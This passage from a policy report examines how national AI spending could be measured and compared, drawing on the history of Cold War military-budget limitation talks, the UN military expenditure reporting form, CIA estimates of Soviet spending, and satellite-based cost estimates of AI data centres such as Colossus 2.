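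An invented example shows how much the results depend on the coefficients. A country spends €40 billion a year on software and computers. Its inventors hold 1,000 computing patents, 100 of them for AI methods such as machine learning. AI's share is therefore 10 per cent, and the method puts AI spending at €4 billion. A second analyst also counts another 100 of the patents, for products that use AI, such as cameras that recognise faces. The share becomes 20 per cent and the estimate doubles to €8 billion, although the country's actual spending has not changed.

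The real coefficients leave even more room for disagreement. In Germany, AI accounted for 2.5 per cent of patents but 15.1 per cent of research publications. Fonteneau and colleagues averaged the two, which gave 8.8 per cent and an estimate of €10.8 billion for AI R&D. That implies total German R&D of about €123 billion, so using patents alone would have put AI R&D at about €3 billion, and using publications alone would have put it at more than €18 billion.

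The published range of €220 billion to €294 billion doesn't reflect this uncertainty. The team produced it by multiplying each coefficient by one plus or minus its standard deviation, a measure of how much the coefficient varies between countries. AI's share of all patents in the EU averages about 3 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points, or 0.024. Multiplying by 1.024 or 0.976 moves the estimate by only 2.4 per cent, even though the share varies widely between countries. More importantly, differences between countries can't reveal an error that affects all of them. If patents overstate AI's part of software spending everywhere, the whole range is too high.

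In a second, more informative test, the same team replaced some of the patent shares with averages that included education or workforce data. The EU total fell by only 6 per cent, but France's fell by 17 per cent and the Netherlands' by 20 per cent, while Romania's rose by 77 per cent. Romania had no AI patents in the data, so the original method gave it no AI software or equipment, while the revised one gave it nearly €2.9 billion. Lithuania had more AI patents than computing and telecoms patents, which is possible because the two categories are defined separately. The original method therefore credited it with a third more AI software and equipment than its total spending on software and equipment.

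The estimate for the largest item in the table, the pay of computing specialists, is also weakly supported. The team had no count of AI specialists by country, so they used the number of university places on courses with AI content. That number does not measure how many people work in AI, and graduates often move abroad.

All this makes €257 billion hard to use as a measure of AI spending in any ordinary sense. An earlier European Commission estimate, which Fonteneau and colleagues cite, put EU investment in 2020 at between €12.7 billion and €16 billion. Spending certainly rose afterwards, but a change in what the estimate includes is much more likely than a sixteenfold rise in three years. The EU's target was €20 billion a year by 2030. The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* describes that target as "largely met" in 2023, but the new estimate for that year is almost 13 times the target,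 so the two probably don't cover the same spending.

The American figures show a similar gap. By the framework's count, the public sector carried out 26 per cent of American AI R&D in 2023, or about €23 billion. NITRD's official total for that fiscal year was $3.1 billion. An American official could honestly report either figure to a foreign government. They differ partly because the framework defines the public sector by activity, so it includes education and health care even when a private university or hospital does the work. The framework also counts defence more fully than NITRD does.

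### Why patents are a poor guide to frontier AI

Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on patents, and that patenting habits and laws differ between countries. The problem is worse for frontier AI than for AI in general.

Patents lag behind spending. The framework multiplied 2023 spending by AI's share of patents in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT set off the boom in large language models. Since then a few companies have spent sums on chips that nobody could have predicted from 2021 patent counts. The time series already contains at least one odd result, a fall in estimated EU investment in software and equipment in 2023 that was mainly due to a fall in AI's share of patents.

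Patent counts also don't measure spending. The method would give far more weight to a company that files 200 patents on AI features for washing machines than to one that spends $5 billion training a model, files a handful of patents and keeps its best methods secret. And because the shares are national, a country that imported large numbers of AI chips for its data centres but filed no AI patents would appear to have bought no AI equipment.

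The framework is still useful because it applies the same steps to public data for every country, so anyone can repeat the calculation and dispute a coefficient. It may also rank large economies correctly, since the American lead in AI R&D is too large for most plausible corrections to remove. But if a treaty relied on it, a government could easily lower its country's measured AI spending by encouraging companies to keep inventions secret, even while real spending grew.

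### What the new national accounts will change

Statistical offices may eventually be able to measure some AI spending without patents. In March 2025, the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for calculating GDP and related figures. This edition is the first to include AI, which it treats as a kind of intellectual property that companies invest in. According to the guidance that Fonteneau and colleagues describe, AI systems will have their own line within computer software. Statisticians will value a system that a company builds for itself by adding a margin to what it cost to build.

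This would be an improvement, because the figures would come from companies' costs. But it would still split a frontier AI project among several headings. The cost of building the model would go under software, the cost of preparing its training data under data, and the cost of the chips under computer equipment, which has no AI line. An analyst who added these headings together would also risk counting the chips twice, because part of their cost belongs in the cost of the model.

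The first national estimates should appear by 2029 or 2030, with experimental ones from some countries earlier. The OECD noted in 2026 that AI investment still had no standard definition as a separate type of asset. Confidentiality may also limit what the new accounts show. Statistical offices usually withhold a figure if readers could work out one company's finances from it, and in most countries very few companies train frontier models.

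### Whose prices to use

Even if governments used identical categories, they would have to convert their figures into one currency. Fonteneau and colleagues used market exchange rates, so their figures measure what countries paid, and part of the American lead in AI R&D may reflect higher pay for American researchers.

The alternative is to compare what the money bought. Call the two countries A and B. For each item, let *q* be the quantity a country bought and *p* the price. The analyst values both countries' purchases at A's prices, or both at B's:

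B's size relative to A, at A's prices = Σ(*p*ᴬ × *q*ᴮ) ÷ Σ(*p*ᴬ × *q*ᴬ)

B's size relative to A, at B's prices = Σ(*p*ᴮ × *q*ᴮ) ÷ Σ(*p*ᴮ × *q*ᴬ)

Σ means "add up over all items", and a result above 1 means B bought more. Here is an invented year of AI spending in which chips are cheap in A and researchers are cheap in B, with all prices converted to dollars at the market rate.

| Item | A buys | B buys | Price in A | Price in B |
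|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 40,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Electricity (terawatt-hours) | 1.0 | 0.5 | $100 million | $60 million |
| Researchers (one year's pay) | 2,000 | 10,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |

At A's prices, A's purchases are worth $4.10 billion and B's are worth $6.25 billion, so B spends 52 per cent more. It is equally correct to use B's prices, at which A's purchases are worth $6.26 billion and B's are worth $3.43 billion, so A spends 83 per cent more.

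The reversal happens because each country buys a lot of whatever is cheap at home, and those purchases look expensive at the other country's prices. B's 10,000 researchers cost it $1 billion but would cost $5 billion in A. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect. American analysts encountered it when they priced Soviet forces in dollars, and a UN group tried in the 1980s to find price indices that would make military budgets comparable.

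A common compromise is to multiply the two ratios and take the square root. In the example, this makes B about 9 per cent smaller than A. The method treats both countries alike, which helps in a negotiation. But nobody in either country pays the average prices it implies, and a government that looks weaker or more generous under another method will ask for that method instead.

The best choice depends on what a government wants to know. If A wants to know the cost of matching B's programme, it should use its own prices. If it wants to know how much B is giving up for AI, B's actual spending as a share of B's economy is more useful. When countries share the cost of safety research, the choice could decide who has paid enough, because much of the money may go on salaries. Suppose the researchers in the example all worked on safety. A and B would each have spent $1 billion on pay, but B would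 have employed five times as many people. B would therefore want contributions measured by the number of researchers, while A would prefer to use dollars.

Published purchasing-power parities don't solve the problem, because they cover everything a country buys, including rent, food and haircuts. Suppose the market rate is 7 yuan to the dollar and the general parity is 3.5. A Chinese company that spends 7 billion yuan on imported chips has bought $1 billion worth, but converting at the general parity would make it $2 billion. That parity might be about right for the wages of the company's junior engineers. For a fair comparison, someone would have to collect prices for each major item and calculate a separate parity for it.

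Even market exchange rates leave some room for choice. Two studies of spending in 2018 used different rates: the dollar figures in Acharya and Arnold's study of China imply about 6.9 yuan to the dollar, and those in the study by Colvin and colleagues imply about 6.6. The difference is only 5 per cent, but it would matter if both sides were close to a spending ceiling.

### Chip prices under export controls

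Export controls make the price of AI chips, the most important price in the comparison, the hardest to find. In an open market, American and Chinese buyers would pay roughly the same for an Nvidia chip, apart from tax and transport. Under controls, a Chinese company may have to choose among an older American chip under licence, a domestic chip, a smuggled chip and computing power rented abroad, each with its own price. Smugglers charge for the risk of arrest, subsidies may lower the price of domestic chips, and the most advanced American chips have no legal price in China.

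Scarcity would normally push prices up, so spending and computing power can move in opposite directions. If controls led Chinese companies to pay twice as much for two-thirds as many chips, their spending on chips would rise by a third while the number they received fell by a third. An American official reading the accounts might mistake the shortage for a build-up. In the invented example, B pays double for its 40,000 chips, so $1.2 billion of its $3.43 billion buys no extra computing power.

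Valuing Chinese chips at American prices would remove the premium, but many of them have no American price because American companies don't buy them. An analyst could estimate a price from performance, so that a Chinese chip half as fast as a $30,000 Nvidia chip would be valued at $15,000. But the same chip might be half as fast as the Nvidia chip when training a model and much closer in speed when answering users' questions. Slower chips also need more electricity and more engineers to do the same job, and those costs appear elsewhere in the accounts.

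Valuing American purchases at Chinese prices would make even less sense. A $60,000 price in China reflects a shortage that the United States deliberately created. Applying that price to the hundreds of thousands of chips in American data centres would double their reported value, and the United States would appear to spend more on AI each time it tightened its controls on China.

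## What happened when rival states tried to compare and limit military budgets?

Diplomats ran into the problems of definition and price when they tried to limit military budgets. Governments discussed such limits at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 and returned to the idea for most of the following century, but never concluded a treaty. They did produce a reporting form, which about a third of the world's governments now fill in, and some careful work on what it would take to check a rival's spending.

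### The League of Nations

Members of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, promised to exchange "full and frank information" about their armaments and military programmes. In July 1923 the League's Council told its staff to start a yearbook of military forces, defence budgets and industries that could be used in war, drawing on official and public documents. The first edition came out in 1924 and covered each country separately. According to UNODA (2019), a history from the UN's disarmament office, the staff did not try to put the budgets into a standard form. Readers therefore had no sound way to compare one country's budget with another's.

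Participation was good. Sixty states reported their defence budgets between 1925 and 1931, according to United Nations (2010), an assessment that UNODA wrote with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). League experts also worked out a method for making budgets comparable, a harder job that took several years. But the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932 ended without a treaty, so no government ever had to keep to a limit measured that way.

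### The Soviet proposals

After the Second World War the Soviet Union took up the idea and made more than 20 proposals to cut military budgets in two decades. Abraham Becker, an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, later sat on one of the UN's expert groups on the subject. His *Soviet Proposals for International Reduction of Military Budgets* (1977) traces the whole series of proposals.

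| Date | Soviet proposal | Provision for checking |
|---|---|---|
| July 1948 | Reduce "war budgets" as part of general arms reduction | Vague international control |
| June 1954 | Cut military spending by at least a third within a year | None |
| May 1955 | Cut spending in line with cuts in forces | A control body with access to budget records |
| March 1956 | Cut budgets by up to 15 per cent, along with forces | The same access, plus official spending figures within a month |
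| October 1958 | Cut the budgets of four powers by 10 to 15 per cent | None |
| March 1962 | Cut spending in stages until all states had disarmed | Inspectors with access to central financial offices |
| September 1973 | Cut the budgets of the Security Council's five permanent members by 10 per cent | None |

The Soviet Union offered access to financial records only as part of much wider disarmament plans. When it proposed budget cuts separately from such plans, as in 1958 and 1973, it offered no way to verify them.

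Western governments also proposed the idea. Britain suggested a freeze on military spending in 1954, and France put forward a detailed plan in 1955. But the UN General Assembly rejected the 1958 Soviet proposal by 39 votes to 10, with 32 abstentions. At the end of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union did coordinate small cuts in their military budgets, though each seems to have wanted the cut for other reasons.

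The 1973 version did better in the Assembly, which approved it by 83 votes to 2, with 38 abstentions. It called for states to cut their military budgets by 10% and give a tenth of the savings to developing countries, so a state with a $100 billion budget would have given $1 billion. The Assembly set up a committee to distribute the money, but China, France, Britain and the United States refused to take their seats, and it never formally met.

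### The arguments in Moscow, the West and Beijing

At an 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva in 1964, Soviet delegates argued at length that a percentage cut in military budgets was the least complicated measure on offer. They said governments wouldn't have to settle technical military questions or show each other how they organised their forces, and each would decide for itself where to save. They also argued that if states of roughly equal strength all cut by the same percentage, the balance between them would stay the same.

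Letting governments choose where to save was also the plan's main weakness. A government could meet a 10 per cent cut by dismissing infantry and clerks and keep building missiles. The American delegate preferred to limit the weapons themselves, and pointed to President Johnson's proposal for a verified freeze on strategic nuclear missiles and bombers. He thought that budgets would fall once tension eased, but that cutting them could not ease it. A percentage cut in AI spending would have the same weakness, since a company could drop its robotics projects and keep training its largest model.

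Western governments' two more serious complaints were that they could not compare the budgets and could not verify the cuts. In 1964 the American delegate asked what exactly each state would reduce, since the Soviet side used "budgets" and "expenditures" interchangeably. The Soviet government published a single annual figure for "defence" with no breakdown, and almost nobody in the West believed it covered everything. Britain's Sir Donald Maitland complained in 1973 of "arbitrary and unverifiable deductions from an unknown quantity".

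China objected for a different reason, saying that equal percentage cuts would be unfair to everyone else because the two superpowers had by far the largest budgets and arsenals. If one power spends 100 and its neighbour spends 10, a 10 per cent cut leaves them spending 90 and 9. The stronger power still outspends its neighbour ten to one, and the neighbour has given up part of a defence that it already thought too weak. Sri Lanka, Mauritius and Pakistan expressed some sympathy for this view in milder terms.

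China's objection was logically sound. The Soviet argument of 1964 applied only to states of roughly equal strength, but by 1973 the Soviet Union was asking five very unequal states to make the same percentage cut. The objection would come up again over AI spending, because an equal percentage cut would preserve the large American lead.

The two blocs also disagreed about what to do first. In 1958 the French delegate, Jules Moch, proposed a conference of financial experts to compare the main powers' budgets, devise a uniform way of presenting them and find some method of control over each state's books. Sweden and Canada made similar suggestions in 1964. The Soviet delegate answered that discussing control before there was an agreement to control was pointless and even harmful. When the Canadian delegate cited the League's success in finding a method, the Soviet delegate replied that the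 world had gained nothing from the League's years of studying budgets except another war.

The two sides disagreed over whether disclosure or cuts should come first, and each wanted the order that suited it. The Western plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its accounts with no promise of a cut in return. Under the Soviet plan, Western governments would have promised a cut before they knew whether they could check Soviet accounts. The League's history doesn't show which order works better, because its experts found a method but its members still failed to agree on limits.

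### What checking the Soviet budget would have taken

In 1964 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency asked the economist Franklyn Holzman how the United States could verify a cut in Soviet military spending. He reported in 1965 and published a revised version as a book ten years later. Becker (1976) described Holzman's findings in *Review of Franklyn D. Holzman, Financial Checks on Soviet Defense Expenditures*.

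About half the book examines where military spending could be hidden. The Soviet government could put it under civilian headings of the state budget or pay for it outside the budget. Any government can do this to some extent, for example by paying for weapons research out of a general science fund. The published defence figure might therefore fall because the government cut military spending, or only because officials moved some of it elsewhere.

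Holzman then looked for a method of checking that would intrude on Soviet secrecy no more than necessary. He kept concluding that Moscow would have to publish its accounts in much greater detail.

His most inventive suggestion was to sample payment records. The Soviet government made its budget payments through Gosbank, the state bank, and every payment left a document. Inspectors could draw some of these documents at random and estimate what share of the money was military. If 12 per cent of 10,000 sampled payments of similar size were military, the true share would very probably lie within about 0.6 percentage points of that figure. If the government then moved a tenth of its military budget to civilian uses, the share would drop to 10.8 per cent, and a second sample of the same size would normally show the change.

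Sampling works only if officials record payments honestly. A larger sample would not expose a payment for tanks that had been recorded as a payment for tractors. Inspectors would have to audit some of the sampled payments rigorously, which could mean following the money to the factory. Holzman acknowledged that these audits might reveal more about the Soviet economy than all the extra statistics he had hoped to avoid requesting. Sampling budget payments would also miss money that never passed through the budget.

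Becker concluded that a stricter agreement would require governments to disclose more. They could make a loose promise of restraint while disclosing little, but a precise percentage cut would require a lot of disclosure. He also thought spending limits needed more information than limits on weapons. A state can count another's missile silos with its national technical means, chiefly satellites, but it can't use them to see payrolls or purchase prices.

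Becker (1977) saw a case for limiting military spending. In *Prospects for agreement to limit Soviet and American military expenditure*, he told Congress that the first strategic arms agreements had not reduced what either superpower spent on strategic forces. A government that accepts a limit on one weapon can spend the savings on another. But he listed four obstacles to a spending agreement: defining military spending, working out how a limit would affect each side's security, verifying the limit, and Soviet secrecy.

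### How the UN built a reporting form

Mexico's delegate, Alfonso García Robles, feared that the 1973 Soviet proposal would lead nowhere, so he added his own, which asked the UN to appoint experts to study how the big military powers could reduce their budgets. The General Assembly passed it the same day.

The group that met in 1974 included a Soviet expert, and its members unanimously adopted a report concluding that states would have to agree on what a military budget includes before they could negotiate cuts. From then on, the Soviet government opposed further technical work as a distraction from real reductions, which led Becker to suspect that it regretted its expert's consent. China also voted against the studies.

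A second group designed the form in 1976 as a large table. The columns divide spending by branch, such as land, naval and air forces, and the rows divide it by purpose, such as running costs, procurement and construction, and research and development. Each purpose has several subheadings, so a government that filled in the whole table would reveal a good deal about its military priorities. The designers wanted this much detail because they expected negotiators to use it to find spending to cut.

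The UN then needed governments to try the form. Eleven had volunteered by 1978: Australia, Austria, Barbados, Canada, Finland, Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. Fourteen took part in the trial of 1979–80, none of them from the Soviet bloc. The panel in charge judged the form practical, and in December 1980 the General Assembly asked all members to complete it every year. The trial showed that governments willing to publish their accounts could fill in the form, but not whether it would work for a secretive government with a planned economy, which was the case that mattered most to the West.

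Another group met in 1981 and 1982 to consider what would happen if states did agree to cut their military budgets. Its report, *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1983), was the first in the UN series to discuss price comparisons and verification in detail. According to UNODA's summary, the report concluded that inspectors would have to check physical things, such as soldiers and equipment, as well as economic figures. Each kind of evidence can be used to check the other. For example, if a government reported enough pay for 400,000 soldiers but inspectors counted 600,000, it would have to explain the difference.

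The same group decided that exchange rates were a poor way to compare military budgets, and that each country needed a purchasing-power parity calculated from military prices. The Assembly asked for a further study to construct these parities. The Soviet bloc, which had abstained on earlier resolutions about the form, voted against this one.

The experts who worked on prices from 1983 to 1985 managed to calculate military price indices and parities for the United Nations' *Reduction of Military Budgets* (1986), but only for the states that had agreed to take part. They used data for 1982 and extended the results back to 1980 and 1981. The military indices differed from the general civilian ones, so converting a defence budget at a general parity would have given the wrong figure.

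But only a few states supplied data. The Soviet Union and its allies submitted no data to the UN's reporting system during the 1980s, so the experts could not test their method on the comparison that had started the argument. The UN never used the parities regularly.

While the experts worked on prices, diplomats in the UN Disarmament Commission spent a decade on a list of principles for cutting budgets. By 1986 they had agreed on everything except the paragraph on transparency and comparable data. Western governments wanted to make widespread use of the reporting form a condition for negotiating cuts, and the Soviet bloc refused. The two sides still disagreed in 1989, when Romania took the text to the General Assembly and won a vote over Western opposition, but no talks on cuts followed.

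### What survives as UNMilEx

The form is still in use as the UN Report on Military Expenditures (UNMilEx). UN resolutions once described it as a step towards smaller budgets and now describe it as a way to build confidence between states.

Governments can choose among four kinds of voluntary report on their military spending, according to UNODA (2026). The standardised form is the full table, the simplified form has only the broad categories, and the single-figure form has only the total. States with no military spending can submit a nil report.

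An average of 23 states a year reported their military spending to the UN in the 1980s, and 32 in the 1990s. The average rose to 74 between 2001 and 2009, after the UN held regional workshops and introduced a simplified form, then fell again. *Practical Guide to State Participation in the UN Report on Military Expenditures* (Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and colleagues, 2022) put the average for recent years at fewer than 50. Participation has since recovered somewhat, with 58 reports in 2024 and 66 in 2025.

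The reports cover less than their number suggests. The United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) lists 62 governments that had reported by July 2025. Only 23 used the full form, while another 23 used the simplified one, seven gave a single figure, eight had nothing to report and one used its own format. Armenia's report, for example, is a single sentence giving a total.

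France was the only permanent member of the Security Council on the list. The United States, China and Russia accounted for 51 per cent of the world's military spending in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026). Unless one of them was among the four governments that reported after July, the 2025 reports leave out at least half of the world's military spending. The reporting form came out of a 1973 Soviet proposal about the five permanent members, four of which were missing from the list.

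Even a full form can leave out a lot of detail. Australia used the standardised version in 2025 but put its entire A$14.1 billion of procurement under "other" and left the lines for aircraft, missiles and ships blank. It reported A$825 million of research and development, all as development and testing. The form has no line for software or AI, so readers can't tell whether any of that money was spent on either.

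Nobody at the UN checks the figures against outside evidence. UNODA's *Military Expenditures* invites others to do so by making the reports public. Some errors are easy to find. Albania's 2025 form gives a total of 6.50 billion leks for construction, but the items listed under it add up to 6.09 billion, and the UN published the form with that discrepancy. The gap is only about 1 per cent of Albania's military spending and looks like a clerical error, but a scheme to police a spending limit would need someone to ask about it.

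SIPRI, which keeps its own database of military spending, has compared the reports with other sources. Governments most often left out military pensions, followed by the cost of administration and command, and then paramilitary forces. These omissions aren't necessarily dishonest. A social security ministry may pay the pensions and an interior ministry may run the paramilitaries, so the money appears in the national accounts but not in the defence figure. Other gaps are harder to trace, such as weapons bought with oil revenue that never enters the budget, or money that armies earn from their own businesses.

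Secrecy only partly explains why so many governments don't report their military spending to the UN. UNODA and SIPRI looked at 90 states that had reported at most once for the years 2002 to 2008. Twenty-one had published no military spending data online, and 25 had published only a total. But 16 had already published enough detail online to fill in at least the UN's simplified form. Some states that did not report to the UN sent figures to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and UNODA and SIPRI wondered whether they did so because those institutions could offer financial benefits. If so, governments would be more likely to report AI spending to a body that gave them something in return.

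UNMilEx also does not include mutual review, so governments can submit a form every year without ever having to answer a question about it. UNODA's *Military Expenditure* suggests that officials from different countries might meet to discuss their reports, and the office offers to help regional organisations arrange such meetings.

### How the CIA estimated Soviet spending

The United States did not wait for Moscow to fill in a form. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) made its own estimates of Soviet military spending, almost entirely without Soviet statistics. It used the building-block method, which means counting what a state has and does, pricing each item and adding up. Becker (1980), in *CIA Estimates of Soviet Military Expenditure*, explained and assessed the method for a congressional committee. To estimate spending in roubles, the analysts worked roughly as follows:

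1. They counted Soviet forces and activities, using satellite photographs and other intelligence.
2. If they knew what an item cost in roubles, they used that price.
3. If they didn't, as with many weapons, they estimated what it would cost in dollars.
4. They converted the dollar cost into roubles, using a ratio between rouble and dollar prices.
5. They added up the results, together with a separate estimate for research and development, the one part that relied on Soviet statistics.

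In symbols, with *q* for the quantity of each item:

Rouble spending = Σ(*q* × rouble price) + Σ(*q* × dollar cost × roubles per dollar) + research and development

The price ratio matters as much as the count. Suppose the analysts count 1,000 new tanks and estimate that each would cost $600,000. At half a rouble to the dollar, the tanks cost 300 million roubles. If the analysts then learn that Soviet factories are less efficient than they thought, and that one rouble to the dollar is more accurate, the estimate doubles to 600 million roubles even though the number of tanks hasn't changed.

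In 1976, the CIA announced that it was doubling its estimates of Soviet military spending in roubles and of the share of the Soviet economy that went to the military. It said the change did not mean that Soviet forces were larger than it had thought. Many government offices had demanded to review the figures before the announcement.

Many people did not believe the CIA's explanation, but the revision was internally consistent. If the same weapons cost twice as many roubles, the Soviet military was no stronger than previously thought, and the economy behind it was under more strain. Critics who favoured higher American defence spending took the new figure as proof that Moscow was determined to gain superiority. Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, took it to mean that the Soviet Union would find it much harder to expand its forces. The revised estimate was compatible with both readings because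 it measured cost, not intentions or strength.

The CIA also made estimates in dollars to compare the size of the two military efforts. It valued everything the Soviet forces had and did at American costs, then compared the total with actual American spending. By 1976 the Soviet total was as much as 60 per cent larger, and the Pentagon used the comparison to argue for a record budget.

The CIA accepted that the Gerschenkron effect enlarged this lead. It said its rough calculations in roubles showed a smaller Soviet lead, but that it couldn't do them in detail because the Soviet Union did not make some American weapons and would have struggled to copy them. The cost of those weapons in roubles would be enormous or impossible to define.

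Becker was only partly convinced by this. He doubted that many weapons fell into that group, and thought the analysts could either price the nearest Soviet substitute or leave such weapons out of both totals. He also noticed that hardly anyone in Washington wanted the calculation. An Air Force general had written in 1976 that it was rather meaningless to Americans, "since we don't spend rubles".

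Other critics attacked the estimates from opposite sides. Before the 1976 revision, the columnist Joseph Alsop rejected an estimate that the Soviet military took 9 per cent of national output, calling it a comforting official theory and arguing that growing evidence contradicted it. On the other side, the writer Daniel Yergin blamed an "arms coalition" for exaggerating the Soviet threat to push up American budgets, and suggested that the CIA had given in to pressure from other agencies. SIPRI, which was more moderate, called the American estimates very uncertain but did not claim they were too high, and it expected no great improvement until Moscow published more.

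Alice Rivlin, who ran the Congressional Budget Office, questioned whether it was necessary to compare American and Soviet military spending. She thought that the United States should spend according to its own objectives, and that it could see changes in Soviet capability without estimating their cost. William Colby, the CIA's director, partly agreed. He told Congress that the agency made the comparison because people asked for it, and that military strength depended on many other things.

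Becker defended the estimates within narrow limits. Tanks and submarines have no common unit except money, so anyone who wants a single total has to price them. But one year's spending measures only what a state adds to its forces, while its strength depends on everything it has accumulated. He therefore thought total spending over a decade was a better guide to military strength than spending in any single year. AI spending has the same limitation, because a company trains models on chips it bought in earlier years as well as on new ones.

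He judged that the CIA had probably missed some items, but saw little evidence that the shortfall was large. Few critics argued that the revised rouble totals were too high. The price ratios were still the weakest part of the estimate and were growing outdated, since the agency was still using 1970 prices in 1980. He wanted it to keep using two rougher methods as cross-checks, one based on the published Soviet budget and the other on machinery production figures. Neither could show how the Soviet Union divided its military spending, but a large disagreement with the main estimate would be a warning that the estimate might be wrong.

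The CIA withheld the details of its estimates to protect its sources, which made its case harder to prove. Outside critics published theirs, so they could seem more trustworthy whether or not their numbers were better. The problem would be worse between countries, because a government that used secret estimates to accuse a rival of breaking a spending treaty would have to reveal how it knew or ask everyone else to take its word.

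### What the Soviet disclosure of 1989 settled

In May 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the new parliament that the year's military budget was 77.3 billion roubles. The government had previously published a figure of about 20 billion. Later that year the Soviet Union joined Britain in writing a UN resolution that accepted the reporting form the Soviets had opposed since the 1970s. The resolution passed by 132 votes to none.

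Gorbachev's announcement showed that Western delegates had been right to reject percentage cuts to a budget whose true size they didn't know. The published figure had left out nearly three-quarters of what the government now admitted to spending. If Moscow had cut the published 20 billion by a tenth and left everything else alone, total military spending would have fallen by less than 3 per cent.

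The new Soviet figure did not settle how much the country really spent on its military. It was still well below the CIA's estimate, and no outside auditor examined it. Soviet officials may have left out some spending again, or the CIA may have priced Soviet weapons too high. Even an honest and complete military budget would have missed part of the cost, because the state set the prices its forces paid for weapons and gave military factories first choice of good materials and skilled workers. The rest of the economy bore that part of the cost.

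The Soviet Union began to disclose more when its rivalry with the West was already easing, so the episode is weak evidence that disclosure can calm a rivalry at its height. The disclosure also came too late to test whether the form could serve as a basis for cutting budgets. The General Assembly took no further steps towards an agreement on cuts after 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

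## Can AI spending be checked from chips, power and data centres?

An outsider can estimate what a frontier AI programme costs without seeing its accounts by counting and pricing its equipment, much as the CIA did with Soviet forces. Most of the money goes on chips, and large numbers of chips need cooling equipment and power connections that satellites can photograph. For a big American data centre, the estimate is probably within a factor of about 1.5 of the true cost. Estimates for China are much less reliable, and satellite images don't show salaries or rented computing power in any country.

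### From cooling fans to dollars

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. It estimates that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, though the share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts use satellite images to estimate what a data centre costs.

The researchers first have to find the site. They usually get a town or county from news stories, company announcements and local permits, then search satellite images of the area for cleared land and very large buildings. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they recognised the buildings because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana. An AI data centre has rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation,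 which a warehouse of the same size would not need. Commercial satellite images are cheap, costing from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

The next step is to work out how much power the site uses. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates the size of the computer. The analysts count the cooling units and measure their fans, then use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat each unit can remove:

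IT power = (heat removed per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the servers and network equipment use, and the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit for the building, works out to almost exactly the same capacity.

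Substations, generators and gas turbines provide a cross-check on estimates of a data centre's power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the analysts had six sources, which gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and they settled on 147 megawatts.

They then convert power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the equipment)

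Recent Nvidia servers use about 1.74 times as much power as their AI chips alone, because other processors, memory and networking also use electricity. If the analysts don't know which chips a company installed, they assume it installed the ones it was buying about three months earlier.

The price comes straight from the power:

Capital cost = IT power in gigawatts × $38 billion

Of the $38 billion, $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for the building, land and utility connections. This calculation doesn't require the number of chips. Epoch AI found that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat, so an analyst who can't tell which chips are inside can still estimate their cost from their power use. Estimating how much computing they can do would be harder.

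In the two cases where the analysts later learned the true cooling capacity, their estimates were almost exactly right. In other cases, the model's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference figure. The model may be less accurate on new sites, because the analysts had adjusted it to fit those same reference figures. They expect 80 per cent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site they estimate at 100 megawatts would usually be between 71 and 140.

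The method can also fail badly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans on the outside, and one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

### Working through Colossus 2

The largest AI data centre in operation is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the cooling equipment in place in June 2026 could support about 850 megawatts of IT power. Assuming each chip uses 1.2 kilowatts, an outsider could estimate that the site can run about 700,000 chips.

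| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 850,000 kilowatts ÷ (1.2 × 1.74) | about 407,000 |
| Servers and networking | 0.85 × $26 billion | $22.1 billion |
| Building, land and utilities | 0.85 × $12 billion | $10.2 billion |
| Total capital cost | | $32.3 billion |

SpaceX has since disclosed enough to test this. It described batches of chips totalling at least 440,000 processors in the filing for its stock-market listing, with servers that use roughly 830 megawatts. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for other equipment, which brings the site to 946 megawatts and its cost to $35.8 billion. The estimate from cooling alone is about 10 per cent lower.

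Even the company's own count is ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 is a package containing two AI chips, but people in the industry often use the name for one of them, so "110,000 GB200 processors" could mean 110,000 chips or 220,000. SpaceX gave a power figure of 210 megawatts for that batch, or 1.9 kilowatts per processor, which is about right for one chip and its share of a server but too little for two.

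An outsider without the filing would have to allow for errors in both power and price. Epoch AI gives no margin of error for its price per gigawatt, so the table below assumes this price could also be wrong by a factor of 1.25. The figures are total cost in billions of dollars.

| IT power | $30.4 billion per gigawatt | $38 billion per gigawatt | $47.5 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 607 megawatts | 18 | 23 | 29 |
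| 850 megawatts | 26 | 32 | 40 |
| 1,190 megawatts | 36 | 45 | 57 |

The extremes differ by a factor of three, but two independent errors are rarely both at their largest in the same direction. Combining them statistically gives an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, or a range of $22 billion to $48 billion.

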